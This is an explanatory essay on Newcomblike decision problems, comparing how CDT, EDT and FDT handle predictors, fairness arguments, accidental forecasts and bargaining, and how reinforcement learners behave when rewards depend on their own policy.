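The ten-box problem looks suspicious because the predictor simulates only TDT agents. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) describes a similar predictor that studies whoever is playing. Hoang divides an agent into a part that forms beliefs and a part that makes decisions. The belief-forming part isn't certain what the other will do, so it gives every option a probability above zero. It judges an option by the reward it expects given that the agent takes that option, as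 EDT does. An option is *counterfactually bad* if another has a higher expected reward.

There are *n* boxes, and the agent must take one:

1. The predictor works out how likely the agent thinks it is to take each box.
2. It finds the lowest-numbered box with a probability of 1/*n* or less. There must be one, because *n* probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be greater than 1/*n*.
3. It puts the reward in that box and leaves the others empty.
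4. The agent knows all this, so it can work out which box is full. But by its own estimate, its chance of taking that box is at most 1/*n*.

The agent must therefore assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to making a counterfactually bad decision. With ten boxes, this is at least 90%. For example, an agent might be 91% sure it will take box 1 and give each of the other nine boxes a probability of 1%. The reward is in box 2, which the agent is 99% sure it won't take. If the agent had been confident of taking box 2, the predictor would have put the reward somewhere else.

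This is Hoang's theorem that no decision system can guarantee the counterfactually best result. It concerns what agents expect of themselves, which can differ from the results they get. A player who mistakenly believed they were equally likely to take any of the ten boxes, but always took box 1, would win every time. The problem is also unfair by Yudkowsky's definition, since two players who take the same box can get different rewards if their beliefs about themselves differ.

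The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. In AIXI's framework, rewards can't depend on how sure the agent is of its own decision, so a predictor can't exploit that uncertainty. Hoang notes that this restriction is unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world and that others can study. He compares the theorem to results in learning theory showing that no single property identifies the good learning algorithms, and suggests that decision theorists might instead look for desirable properties that only certain kinds of decision procedure have.

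### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The dispute about fairness is much older than TDT. When one-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, two-boxers usually answer that the predictor reserved the riches for the irrational. Lewis, who took this answer from Gibbard and Harper, conceded that one-boxers could consistently reject it. To prove this, he imagined a predictor who openly puts a million in the box for anyone who will make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxers can expect a million, so one-boxing is rational by that standard after all. The same goes for two-boxing. If the choices are tied, the predictor never leaves a million, but then taking both boxes is $1,000 better, so they aren't tied. Every case leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor can exist.

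Two-boxers mainly reply that they never had a million to choose, which philosophers now call the *opportunity defence*. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed challenges this defence by comparing it with a standard example from debates about free will. In the example, a hidden controller wants a person to make a certain choice and would step in if they were about to choose differently, but the person makes that choice unaided. People who use such cases typically say that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees can't use the opportunity defence. Two-boxers who reject that view of the example could still use it.

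In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow presents a two-boxer who tries to keep a connection between rational choice and money. The two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not just having it. In Newcomb's problem, taking the second box adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor has left. One-boxers can object that this reasoning already assumes the choice doesn't affect the million.

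#### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Two-boxers have also looked for games in which followers of EDT end up poorer. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007) describes a series of baseball games that the Yankees win 90% of the time against the Red Sox. Before each game, Mary must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

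If Mary follows EDT, she always backs the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1 when she hears that she will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 when she hears that she will lose. A follower of CDT treats the result of the game as settled and backs the Yankees.

| | Backing the Yankees | Backing the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| Told "you will win" | +$1, in 90% of games | +$2, in 10% of games |
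| Told "you will lose" | −$2, in 10% of games | −$1, in 90% of games |
| Average | +$0.70 | −$0.70 |

The Red Sox bet is $1 better after either announcement, but people who bet on the Yankees hear the good announcement far more often. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever the opaque box contains, but one-boxers find the million far more often. In the baseball bet, EDT's follower points to the advantage within each row and CDT's follower points to the average, which is the reverse of how they argue in Newcomb's problem.

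In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) draw on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in affecting the past to argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They also argue that Arntzenius averages over the wrong group of bets. Schwarz explains in a blog post that, on Ahmed's view, we should compare only people who had the same information when they chose. Among those who hear the same announcement, backing the Red Sox always pays more.

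Schwarz replies that this test already assumes EDT. He agrees that such comparisons mean nothing unless everyone faces the same choice. If a host offers CDT's followers a five-star menu and EDT's followers a choice between rotten meat and stale bread, the meals are no evidence about decision theory. But each side has its own idea of what "the same choice" means:

| What must be the same for a fair comparison | Who does better in Newcomb's problem | Who does better if both boxes are transparent |
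|---|---|---|
| What players know when they choose | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| Everything outside the players' control, including the boxes' contents | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| Only the rules of the game | One-boxers | One-boxers |

The first test agrees with EDT, the second with CDT and the third with FDT. Schwarz prefers the second but admits he can't justify it without assuming something his opponents reject. He concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question. He has the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of a fair problem, which requires the outcome to depend only on how the agent behaves or would behave. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem doesn't meet this definition, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

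#### Equal opportunities

Wells tried to satisfy both sides by adding a predictor to the earlier coin-toss game. The coin alone still decides whether the box holds the $6,000 check or the $4,000 invoice, and players may still take it for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000. The predictor forecasts which they will do and then sets a light:

- It is on if the box holds the check and the predictor expects the player to take the box for free.
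- It is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the player to pay.
- Otherwise, a second coin toss decides.

Players can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Eva follows EDT, and we assume for simplicity that she thinks the predictor is perfect. If she saw the light on and paid $3,000, she would conclude that the box held the check, for a sure gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free would carry a one-in-three chance of the invoice, for an average gain of $2,667. If she saw the light off, she would lose an average of $3,667 by paying and a certain $4,000 by taking the box for free.

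Eva would therefore pay $3,000 whatever she saw, and before looking she expects this to lose her $2,000 on average. She avoids that loss by paying the $2,000 fee and then taking the box for free, which loses her $1,000 on average, including the fee. Casey, who follows CDT, looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells had not described a decision problem in which EDT's followers do worse than CDT's. He finds four possible decision problems in the story, and EDT's followers do at least as well in each. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) summarizes the objection as a complaint that Eva and Casey start with different evidence, since each knows which theory they will follow later. Weatherson answers that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer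 expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one. If the difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it also undermines the original argument for one-boxing.

Weatherson adds a game that avoids the complaint. A player sees a fair coin land and says "up" or "down". A demon, who has already predicted the player's plan for both results, hears the word and tries to guess the coin. The player's payoffs are:

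| Coin and word | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "up" after heads. After tails, an EDT player reasons that saying "up" would mean the demon had expected "up" in both cases. The demon would then learn nothing from the word and guess at random, so the player would average 34. Saying "down" would mean the demon had expected "down" and would guess tails, for a payoff of 44, so the player says "down". But then "up" is a sure sign of heads, so the player gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall.

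Under Gallow's version of CDT (other versions differ on this case), the player also says "up" after tails. The demon always has to guess at random, so the player averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall. Both players know they would say "up" after heads, so different expectations about their own choices can't explain the gap.

Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently appeal to average earnings, but not that EDT is false. He argues that these earnings depend on a payoff that doesn't affect what EDT recommends at the moment of choice. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the player who follows EDT would average more, although neither player would choose differently. The players disagree only about what to say after tails, when that prize is already out of reach.

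Weatherson leaves open whether theories like Levinstein and Soares's FDT can use the argument. An agent using policy selection at least takes the prize into account. Choosing a plan before the toss, it would always say "up", because hiding the coin from the demon gains far more after heads than it loses after tails. Defenders of policy selection must still explain why a player who has already seen tails should give up 10 points for a prize they can no longer win.

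## Does a prediction have to be deliberate to matter?

Weatherson's demon sets out to predict the player, like nearly all the predictors so far. But something can match a person's choices without anyone intending it to. A nervous face may give away a plan, or someone who guesses at random may be right every time. And a deliberate prediction may not matter at all. If someone simulated a player perfectly and then locked the result in a drawer, the player would have no reason to care.

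A forecast can give a fixed rule its advantage without anyone trying to predict anything. It does so when the forecast would have been different if the player's policy had been different, and something that affects the player's payoff responds to the forecast. A player who wants to choose a policy for this reason also needs grounds for believing that both conditions hold.

### How forecasts come to match choices

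The table gives the three theories' verdicts on Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, sorted by what makes the forecast match the choice:

| Source of the match | Would the forecast change with the player's policy? | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation of the player | Yes | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| A reading of the player's character or past choices | Usually, at least in part | Both | One | One, if the link is strong enough |
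| A by-product of something done for another purpose | Only if it reflects how the player decides | Both | One | One or both, depending on the link |
| Two agents who happen to reason alike | Yes | Both | One | One |
| A fixed trait, such as a gene or nationality | No | Both | One, if the player can't tell which trait they have | Both |
| Pure coincidence | No | Both | Both, unless the match will continue | Both |

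CDT gives the same answer in every row because the player's choice can no longer affect the forecast. EDT's answers assume that the player doesn't already know what the predictor has found.

A prediction can be a by-product of records kept for another purpose. Suppose a hotel writes down what its guests eat so that it can bill them, and the kitchen later uses the bills to decide what to buy. A guest with different habits would then find different food.

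The case in the fourth row needs no predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two prisoners who reason identically and must each cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Neither tries to predict the other's choice, but under FDT each should cooperate, because the same reasoning will produce both choices. Yudkowsky and Soares extend this to two species that have never met but have independently adopted the same decision theory. Their choices would match for the same reason that two working calculators give the same answer.

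Two calculators might also both happen to be pink. If one had been green, the other would still have been pink, so this kind of match doesn't matter in FDT.

An online parable shows that even an elaborate, deliberate prediction can belong in the row for fixed traits. A billionaire called Mr Psi puts $1 in a transparent box and interviews each guest for hours about their life, religion and favourite philosophers. He then puts $1,000 in an opaque box if he expects the guest to take that box alone. His records show that guests who took one box averaged $216 and guests who took both averaged $113. They also show that he ignores every answer except whether the guest believes in God:

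| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Believers | 40 guests, $1,000 each | 31 guests, $1,001 each |
| Non-believers | 145 guests, $0 each | 247 guests, $1 each |
| Average | $216 | $113 |

Like Neal's philosophy student, a guest who has read the records can work out what is in the box, so even EDT recommends taking the extra dollar.

The *tickle defence* extends this argument to traits that people can't look up. In the smoking-lesion story, the lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, which they can feel. Suppose 80% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Someone who feels the craving already knows they probably have the lesion, and smoking gives them no further evidence of it, so EDT allows them to smoke. Philosophers say that the known craving *screens off* the choice from the lesion.

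The defence requires people to know their own inclinations. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) quotes Lewis as accepting the defence for fully rational agents. Lewis added that decision theory should also guide people who know themselves less well.

To tell a trait from a real prediction, Price proposes randomly assigning players to take one box or both and seeing whether the one-boxers still get richer. If a gene determines the forecast, they won't. The test is very strict because no realistic predictor could foresee a random assignment. Price accepts this and recommends one-boxing only when the predictor has nearly supernatural foresight.

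The result also depends on when the assignment happens. If the organisers assign players and train them before the predictor meets them, a good judge of character may notice the training, and the one-boxers will get rich. Parfit's driver would pass this early version of the test but fail a late version, in which a coin toss in town decides whether the hitchhiker pays. Sjölander's measure, based on what would happen if someone installed a different decision theory in the population, is closer to the early version, which is the relevant one for anyone choosing a policy.

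### The lucky predictor

Suppose a predictor has been right twenty times out of twenty, entirely by luck. A player who knows this should think the next forecast has only a one-half chance of being right. That chance is too low for even EDT to recommend taking one box, so all three theories recommend taking both despite the perfect record.

Usually the player can't be sure whether the predictor is skilled or lucky. Someone guessing at random has about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. A skilled predictor who is right 99% of the time is 1.98 times as likely as a guesser to get each prediction right. A player who initially gave skill one chance in a million should therefore raise this to about 46% after twenty successes in a row.

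EDT recommends taking one box long before that. A chance of skill of roughly 0.1% is enough to lift the overall accuracy above 0.5005, and the same player would reach that level after eleven successes. An FDT agent would also need some reason to think the skill comes from modelling players, since someone who reads traits could have the same record.

This calculation doesn't work if the player met the predictor *because* of the record. If a million people each guess twenty times, about one of them will be right every time, and anyone who looks for a perfect record should expect to find that person.

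Price describes a stranger case, in which an accidental match is sure to continue. A player may bet on a fair coin, winning $100 for correctly calling heads or $50 for correctly calling tails. An informant who can see the future truthfully says that when this player bets, the coin will land tails about 99% of the time. The coin is still fair, and nothing connects it to the player. Based on the known chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and tails $25. Based on the informant's evidence, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50.

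Lewis, though a two-boxer, thought that evidence of this kind should override known chances. He called it an "obvious blunder" to stay at 50% after learning that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses. Price argues that this view is hard to reconcile with Lewis's own version of CDT. Suppose the player may also decline to bet. The informant's figure now holds only if the player bets, and Lewis's theory excludes evidence that comes from the player's own act. The theory therefore uses the 50% chance and recommends heads, so adding an option that no sensible player would take reverses its advice.

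In Price's next example, the opaque box will hold $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. The informant reports that in 99% of future games, the coin lands tails for players who take one box and heads for players who take both. EDT recommends taking one box, as it does with a 99% accurate predictor. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice can't affect the coin. FDT presumably also recommends taking both, because the coin doesn't run anyone's decision procedure.

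Price thinks the player should take one box, for the same reason that Lewis would bet on tails. A two-boxer can point out that someone who bet on tails and won would have lost by betting on heads, but someone who finds the million after taking one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

Price denies that last claim. On his proposal, an act causes an outcome if a rational agent deciding whether to perform the act should treat it as evidence for the outcome. So taking one box does make tails more likely. Two-boxers may feel that Price has redefined "cause". He lets them keep the old meaning, but asks them to explain why causes in that sense should guide choices when they conflict with the evidence.

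Lewis said he had no firm views about such cases. Lu's doubts about Death's uncannily accurate predictions also apply here, because it is hard to see what could justify trusting the informant.

### When does a trait-reader become a predictor?

FDT treats a lesion and a simulation differently, but the philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that it has no good way to tell them apart. The predictor might rely only on the player's nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. Or it might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the player's favourite colour and that the player will struggle to leave the box behind. Most ways of predicting better than chance don't involve running the player's reasoning, so MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was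 meant to show its appeal.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that a forecast based on the player's nationality doesn't depend on their decision in the sense FDT requires. MacAskill thinks FDT loses much of its original motivation with this reply, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

Players who take one box get rich in both versions. But a Scot who privately switched to taking both would lose nothing, and neither would a player who did so against Sjölander's predictor, which looks only at age, sex and education. Defenders of FDT can reasonably base their case on this difference between a predictor that reads a trait and one that simulates the player. They can't then also argue that one-boxing must be right simply because one-boxers are rich.

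Even a prediction based on a trait can depend partly on policy. One of MacAskill's readers imagines that 10% of Scots heard the same fairy tale as children and that it shapes how they think about the boxes. A Scot in this group who imagines deciding differently should imagine the whole group doing the same. The share of Scots making each choice would then move by ten percentage points, which matters if it changes what the predictor expects of Scots.

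MacAskill's second objection concerns borderline cases. Suppose a physical condition called S makes people take one box and also, by some mindless process, puts money in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose another agent looks at S, works out that it will make the player take one box, and puts the money in. This looks like a prediction, so FDT presumably recommends taking one box. But there are many possible cases in between, such as an agent that only half understands what it is doing. Somewhere among these cases, a tiny physical change must flip the recommendation, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small change could matter.

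Other theories have sharp switches too. Someone choosing between two hotels will eventually change their mind if the one they prefer keeps raising its price by a penny. Such a switch is harmless because the two options are almost equally good when it happens.

FDT's switch to one-boxing could be harmless for the same reason. The advantage of one-boxing rises smoothly as the link between the player's decision procedure and the forecast grows stronger. FDT's advice changes at the point where the two options are equally good, which is 0.001, the same threshold as in Sjölander's comparison.

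The objection is stronger if a process either runs the player's algorithm or doesn't, so that the link can't grow gradually. MacAskill doubts that there is even a fact about whether a process runs a particular algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive". The machines' inner workings don't determine which description is right. Under some interpretation, even part of the US economy might be running the player's algorithm, and FDT would then treat the player as deciding for it too.

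Schwarz also objects that FDT requires agents to imagine something impossible. If an agent's procedure outputs "one box", it is mathematically impossible for it to output "both" in the same situation. Mathematicians reason from impossible assumptions only to derive contradictions, and a contradiction implies every statement. By that standard, if FDT had recommended both boxes, the opaque box would have been empty and would also have contained a million.

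FDT also doesn't specify what else should change in the imagined situation. If FDT's recommendations in other problems also change, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of its benefits in another. Schwarz wonders why agents don't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here", which involves nothing impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, but they regard the gap as technical. Mathematicians can think usefully about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them. CDT also has to take a description of causes and effects as given, but there are far better methods for discovering causes than for reasoning from false mathematics.

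### A pragmatic version of FDT

A proposal from 2026, called *pragmatic FDT* or p-FDT, tries to avoid both problems. The agent doesn't ask whether two processes are really the same algorithm. It looks for a match that it can test and profit from:

1. Work out which action CDT recommends and what that action is worth.
2. Search for processes in the world that probably match the agent's own decision-making, after some relabelling of inputs and outputs.
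3. For each match, find the policy that would be best if the other process followed it too. Weight this by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assume that the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. Adopt the best such policy if it is worth more than CDT's action. If not, do what CDT recommends.

The two calculators match because anyone can translate between them by adding or removing a minus sign. The economy doesn't count unless the agent can find the match and use it, and nobody has suggested how the agent could do that.

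The agent finds matches by ordinary means, such as comparing code or running two programs on many inputs to see whether their outputs differ. It can also run randomised trials on a supposed predictor to check that the predictor isn't just detecting a trait.

For example, suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty if there is no match. Taking both boxes, which is CDT's action, is then worth $501,000. If a match is real with probability *h*, taking only the opaque box is worth 500,000 + 500,000*h* dollars, so the agent takes one box if *h* is above 0.002.

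The comparison can go wrong if the agent starts out too confident that the box is full. At 99.95% confidence, the agent would value CDT's action at $1,000,500. One-boxing never pays that much, so the agent would take both boxes even against a perfect simulator.

The proposal accepts MacAskill's claim that the advice must switch, and adds further switches:

| Predictor | p-FDT's advice |
|---|---|
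| Knows only the player's nationality | Take both |
| Is a shrewd person with good instincts | Usually take both |
| Simulates the player | Take one |
| Simulates a player who can tell when it is in a simulation | Take one if simulated, both if real |

On this view, the advice switches where a usable match appears or changes, so it follows what the agent can influence. The second row is doubtful, because with the usual payoffs even a slight ability to read the player's policy makes one-boxing worthwhile, and Parfit's driver is shrewd enough to have that ability.

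Agents that are better at finding matches will choose differently from agents that are worse at it, and both may be following the theory correctly. An agent that finds no match behaves like a CDT agent. The proposal therefore avoids the metaphysical question by making the right choice depend on the agent's skill. Critics who wanted a general standard of rationality may not accept this. A predictor could also defeat the proposal by rewarding p-FDT agents for taking their second-best option.

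### Forecasts of what would have happened

The same proposal separates two kinds of predictor. A *straight predictor* forecasts what the player will do and doesn't visibly change the situation, as in Newcomb's original problem. A *counterfactual predictor*, like the driver in the desert or the predictor with transparent boxes, forecasts what the player would do in a situation that may never arise.

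MacAskill's Bomb case shows why the distinction matters. A player must take one of two boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that the player would take the right one, and put nothing in it if she predicted that the player would take the left. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. Her note says that she predicted the player would take the right box, and that the bomb is in the left. The player is the last person in the universe, so no one else will ever learn of the choice.

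According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because an agent who reliably takes the left box will almost never face a bomb. CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 to take the right box. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must tell people who are certain of the outcomes to choose the best one.

The note is informative only if the predictor is a counterfactual one. If she wrote it before making her forecast, it can't reveal where the bomb is, so she must have predicted what the player would do after reading such a note. She therefore resembles a criminal who encrypts a company's files only if he expects the company to pay, provided that he loses something by attacking a company that refuses. The proposal treats every counterfactual predictor as another player who gives a best response to the forecast. This description fits the predictor's behaviour even if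 she has no aims.

On average, a player who always goes left does better than one who always pays, unless being burned is worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes a comparison with passengers whose plane crashes. We judge their decision to fly by what they knew when they boarded. But unlike the passengers, who didn't know their plane would crash, the player knows about the bomb when choosing.

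Schwarz gives a milder example, in which someone can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz answers that the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. A defender of FDT could object that paying $1 to avoid ruin is tempting whether or not refusing is the better policy. The same disagreement arises over whether the hitchhiker should pay in town.

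### Leaks in daily life

Nate Soares, who wrote the FDT paper with Yudkowsky, argues that accidental forecasts are everywhere, not only in stories about bombs and demons. People form first impressions almost instantly and read each other's faces for signs that are hard to control. Before they hire someone or share a home, they usually try to find out what the other person is like. When Soares worked at Google and needed several team leads to approve a project, he tailored his pitch to how he expected each of them to decide.

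Soares also knows two people who can't keep a job and blame bad luck. Each thinks every time that being unreliable is the best choice available, and neither can be unreliable without looking unreliable. After a reader objected that correlation alone wasn't enough, Soares added that the leaked information must be something that would have differed if the person had been going to act differently.

His clearest example is a job interview. The job is worth $100,000, and the interviewer decides mainly on the candidate's demeanour:

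| | Confident demeanour | Shy demeanour |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate acts boldly | $100,000 | −$10 (the interviewer laughs) |
| Candidate acts timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

Acting timidly is at least as good as acting boldly in both columns, and it saves $10 if the candidate looks shy. A candidate who reasons this way during the interview will therefore be timid. But people who know they will be timid look shy, so this candidate gets nothing, while a candidate who knows they will be bold looks confident and gets the job. If demeanour matches behaviour with probability *p*, boldness has the higher average payoff whenever *p* is above about 0.500025.

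In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni explains the same interview without any unusual kind of dependence. Resolving beforehand to be bold *causes* the candidate to look confident, so a CDT agent has an ordinary reason to do it. If the candidate hasn't resolved to be bold and notices in the interview that they look shy, acting boldly can't undo the first impression. The tickle defence applies because the candidate already knows they look shy. Boldness is usually a sign of confidence, but not in a candidate who acts boldly only because a theory about correlations recommends it, and who gets laughed at as a result.

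The right account depends on what produces a confident demeanour. If resolving to be bold is enough, DiGiovanni's account works. If candidates look confident only when they really will be bold, a case-by-case reasoner faces the hitchhiker's problem, because it foresees that it will break its resolution to save $10. DiGiovanni replies that a real commitment removes the option of being timid, but not everyone can make one. One of Soares's readers suggests a third possibility, that confident people are those who don't mind being laughed at. In that case demeanour is a fixed trait, and shy candidates may as well be timid.

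DiGiovanni gives similar explanations for Soares's other examples. A poker player who keeps a straight face is controlling what the opponents see, which is ordinary cause and effect. A commenter objects that trying to look like someone who won't fold is different from being someone who won't. For the example of people whose faces reveal that they are untrustworthy, DiGiovanni suggests that seriously considering a selfish act produces the telltale expression.

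If that is right, a fixed rule can win by ordinary causation. A case-by-case reasoner who considers cheating each time may put people off even if they always decide against it, while someone who would never think of cheating has nothing to hide.

DiGiovanni counts a problem as Newcomblike only if the non-causal dependence is strong enough to change what someone should do, and he thinks such problems are uncommon. He allows that people have imperfect insight into their own motives, but expects it to be good enough for the tickle defence to work. Neither he nor Soares offers measurements. People constantly forecast each other without meaning to, which gives them good reason to build reliable habits. It is much less clear how often CDT would still lead them to choose badly after they have taken their own inclinations into account.

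### Learning another player's choice by accident

A player can also become the predictor by accident. Suppose Ann and Ben are playing the demand game for $10, and Ben bends down to pick up a pencil and sees that Ann has written 9. His best response is now to demand 1, as it is for the predictor in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Ann's number doesn't have to come from a person. If Ben doesn't know he is playing against the rock from *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, he will probably write 5, and both sides will get nothing. If he sees the 9 painted on the rock, he will write 1, and the rock will get $9. The rock has no aims and did nothing to inform Ben, but seeing its number is enough to change what he writes.

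Ben is better off for having looked, since he gets $1 instead of nothing. What hurts him is being *expected* to look. Suppose that 10% of his opponents write 9 whatever happens, and the rest write 5 unless they expect him to see their number, in which case they write 9. Ben's average earnings are:

- $4.50 if he never sees the number and always writes 5.
- $4.60 if he sees it, gives his best response, and nobody expected him to see it.
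- $1.00 if he sees it, gives his best response, and everybody expected this.

A truly accidental glimpse is therefore worth 10 cents to him, while a reputation for seeing people's numbers costs him $3.60. Ann could exploit that reputation by leaving her paper where he is sure to see it.

Ben can protect himself in two ways. He can arrange not to see the number and make sure Ann knows he won't see it. Game theory predicts that bargainers will sometimes commit to not seeing the other side's demand. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) points out that this move can seem counter-intuitive. Or Ben can adopt a policy of writing 5 whatever he sees. This costs him the 10 cents that accidental glimpses would have brought, but if Ann knows about the policy, she gains nothing by showing him a 9.

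Both methods require him to act before he learns the number, which is one reason for the hurry described in *The Commitment Races problem*. A player that can calculate what others will do has a harder time, because it may work out an opponent's demand while thinking about something else. It could decide early to avoid thinking about opponents who might exploit it, but it would have to recognise which lines of thought lead to their demands without completing them.

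## Do learning and evolution produce the winning rule?

People mostly keep habits that have worked for them or inherit ones that worked for their ancestors, rather than deriving them from a decision theory. If a fixed rule earns more than case-by-case reasoning, trial and error or natural selection might find it even if no one has settled which decision theory is correct. Selection can do this when others can detect an agent's type, but standard learning methods often lead agents away from the winning rule.

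### What regret leaves out

In *reinforcement learning*, a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. The theory usually assumes that the reward and the next situation depend only on the current situation, the action and chance. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, they can also depend directly on the program's policy, meaning the probability that it takes each action.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and gave the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving looks well worth the extra travel time. But if the car always drives carefully, other drivers learn to cut it off, so its journeys take much longer and it loses some of the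 safety benefit.

Learning theorists usually judge an algorithm by its *regret*, which compares its earnings with those of the best single action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this comparison ignores how an opponent would have reacted. Let *r*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) be the reward in round *t*, which can depend on all the player's actions so far. Two kinds of regret subtract the player's actual total from different alternatives:

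- Ordinary regret uses the highest total of *r*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *b*) for any single action *b*. The opponent reacts to what the player really did, as if the player had secretly switched to *b*.
- *Policy regret* uses the highest total of *r*ₜ(*b*, …, *b*). The opponent reacts to a player who has chosen *b* all along.

Suppose someone plays Newcomb's problem 100 times. The opaque box is empty in the first round, and after that it holds the million only if the player took one box in the previous round. A player who always takes both boxes earns $100,000. With the boxes filled the same way, taking only the opaque box every time would have earned nothing, so the player's ordinary regret is zero. But a player who took one box from the start would have earned $99 million, so the policy regret is $98.9 million.

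An algorithm can keep its ordinary regret low by provoking the opponent into making every option equally bad. Arora and colleagues remark that such an algorithm learns only to make the alternatives it is compared with look bad.

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory, because an opponent might punish the player's first move forever. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the player can repeat each action for more rounds than that and compare the averages. In the example above, with batches of ten rounds, one-boxing averages at least $900,000 a round and two-boxing at most $101,000. A learner that treats each batch as a single choice will learn that one-boxing pays more.

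### Why learners end up taking both boxes

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. These learners also explore by occasionally trying other actions.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box can hold 10. The predictor knows the learner's probability *q* of taking one box and fills the opaque box with that probability. The average rewards are:

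- Taking one box: 10*q*
- Taking both: 10*q* + 5
- Following the policy: *q* × 10*q* + (1 − *q*)(10*q* + 5) = 5 + 5*q*

Always taking one box is the best policy and earns 10. But for any given *q*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and its policy settles down, the policy must be ratifiable. Every action it still takes must be the best one, given that the learner follows this policy. The following steps show why a learner that keeps exploring can't settle on one-boxing:

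1. Suppose that it does settle on one box. The predictor fills the opaque box, and the learner correctly values one-boxing at 10.
2. While exploring, it occasionally takes both boxes. The predictor still expects one-boxing, so the learner gets 15.
3. The learner's estimate for two-boxing rises above 10, and it switches.
4. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty. Two-boxing pays only 5, but an occasional attempt at one-boxing pays nothing, so the learner keeps taking both.

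The learner ends up with half of what the fixed rule earns, although its estimates are accurate. Exploration draws it away from one-boxing. If the learner doesn't explore forever, the theorem requires only that the actions it still takes be equally good. A learner that stopped trying two boxes early enough could keep taking one, because it would never discover that taking two can pay 15.

Some ratifiable policies are optimal, such as choosing a city at random in Death in Damascus. Bell and colleagues ran simulations of a version in which going to Aleppo is worth 5 even if Death is there. The best policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, averages 6.67, while always going there averages 5.

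The learners in these simulations chose actions with higher estimates more often and became less random over time. Bell and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations at each of many rates of decline in randomness, and 510,000 at some of them, and checked the results after 5,000 rounds. The learners reliably found the best policy, a mixture of actions, if their randomness declined slowly enough. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional exploration, can't settle on this mixture.

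Other learners may never settle. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Because wins and losses are equally likely, any mixture of moves loses on average, while always playing rock earns 0. But when a learner usually plays rock, so does its opponent, so the learner shifts to paper, and then to scissors for the same reason. In the simulations, learners kept switching moves but took longer and longer to do so. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never converge, but haven't proved it.

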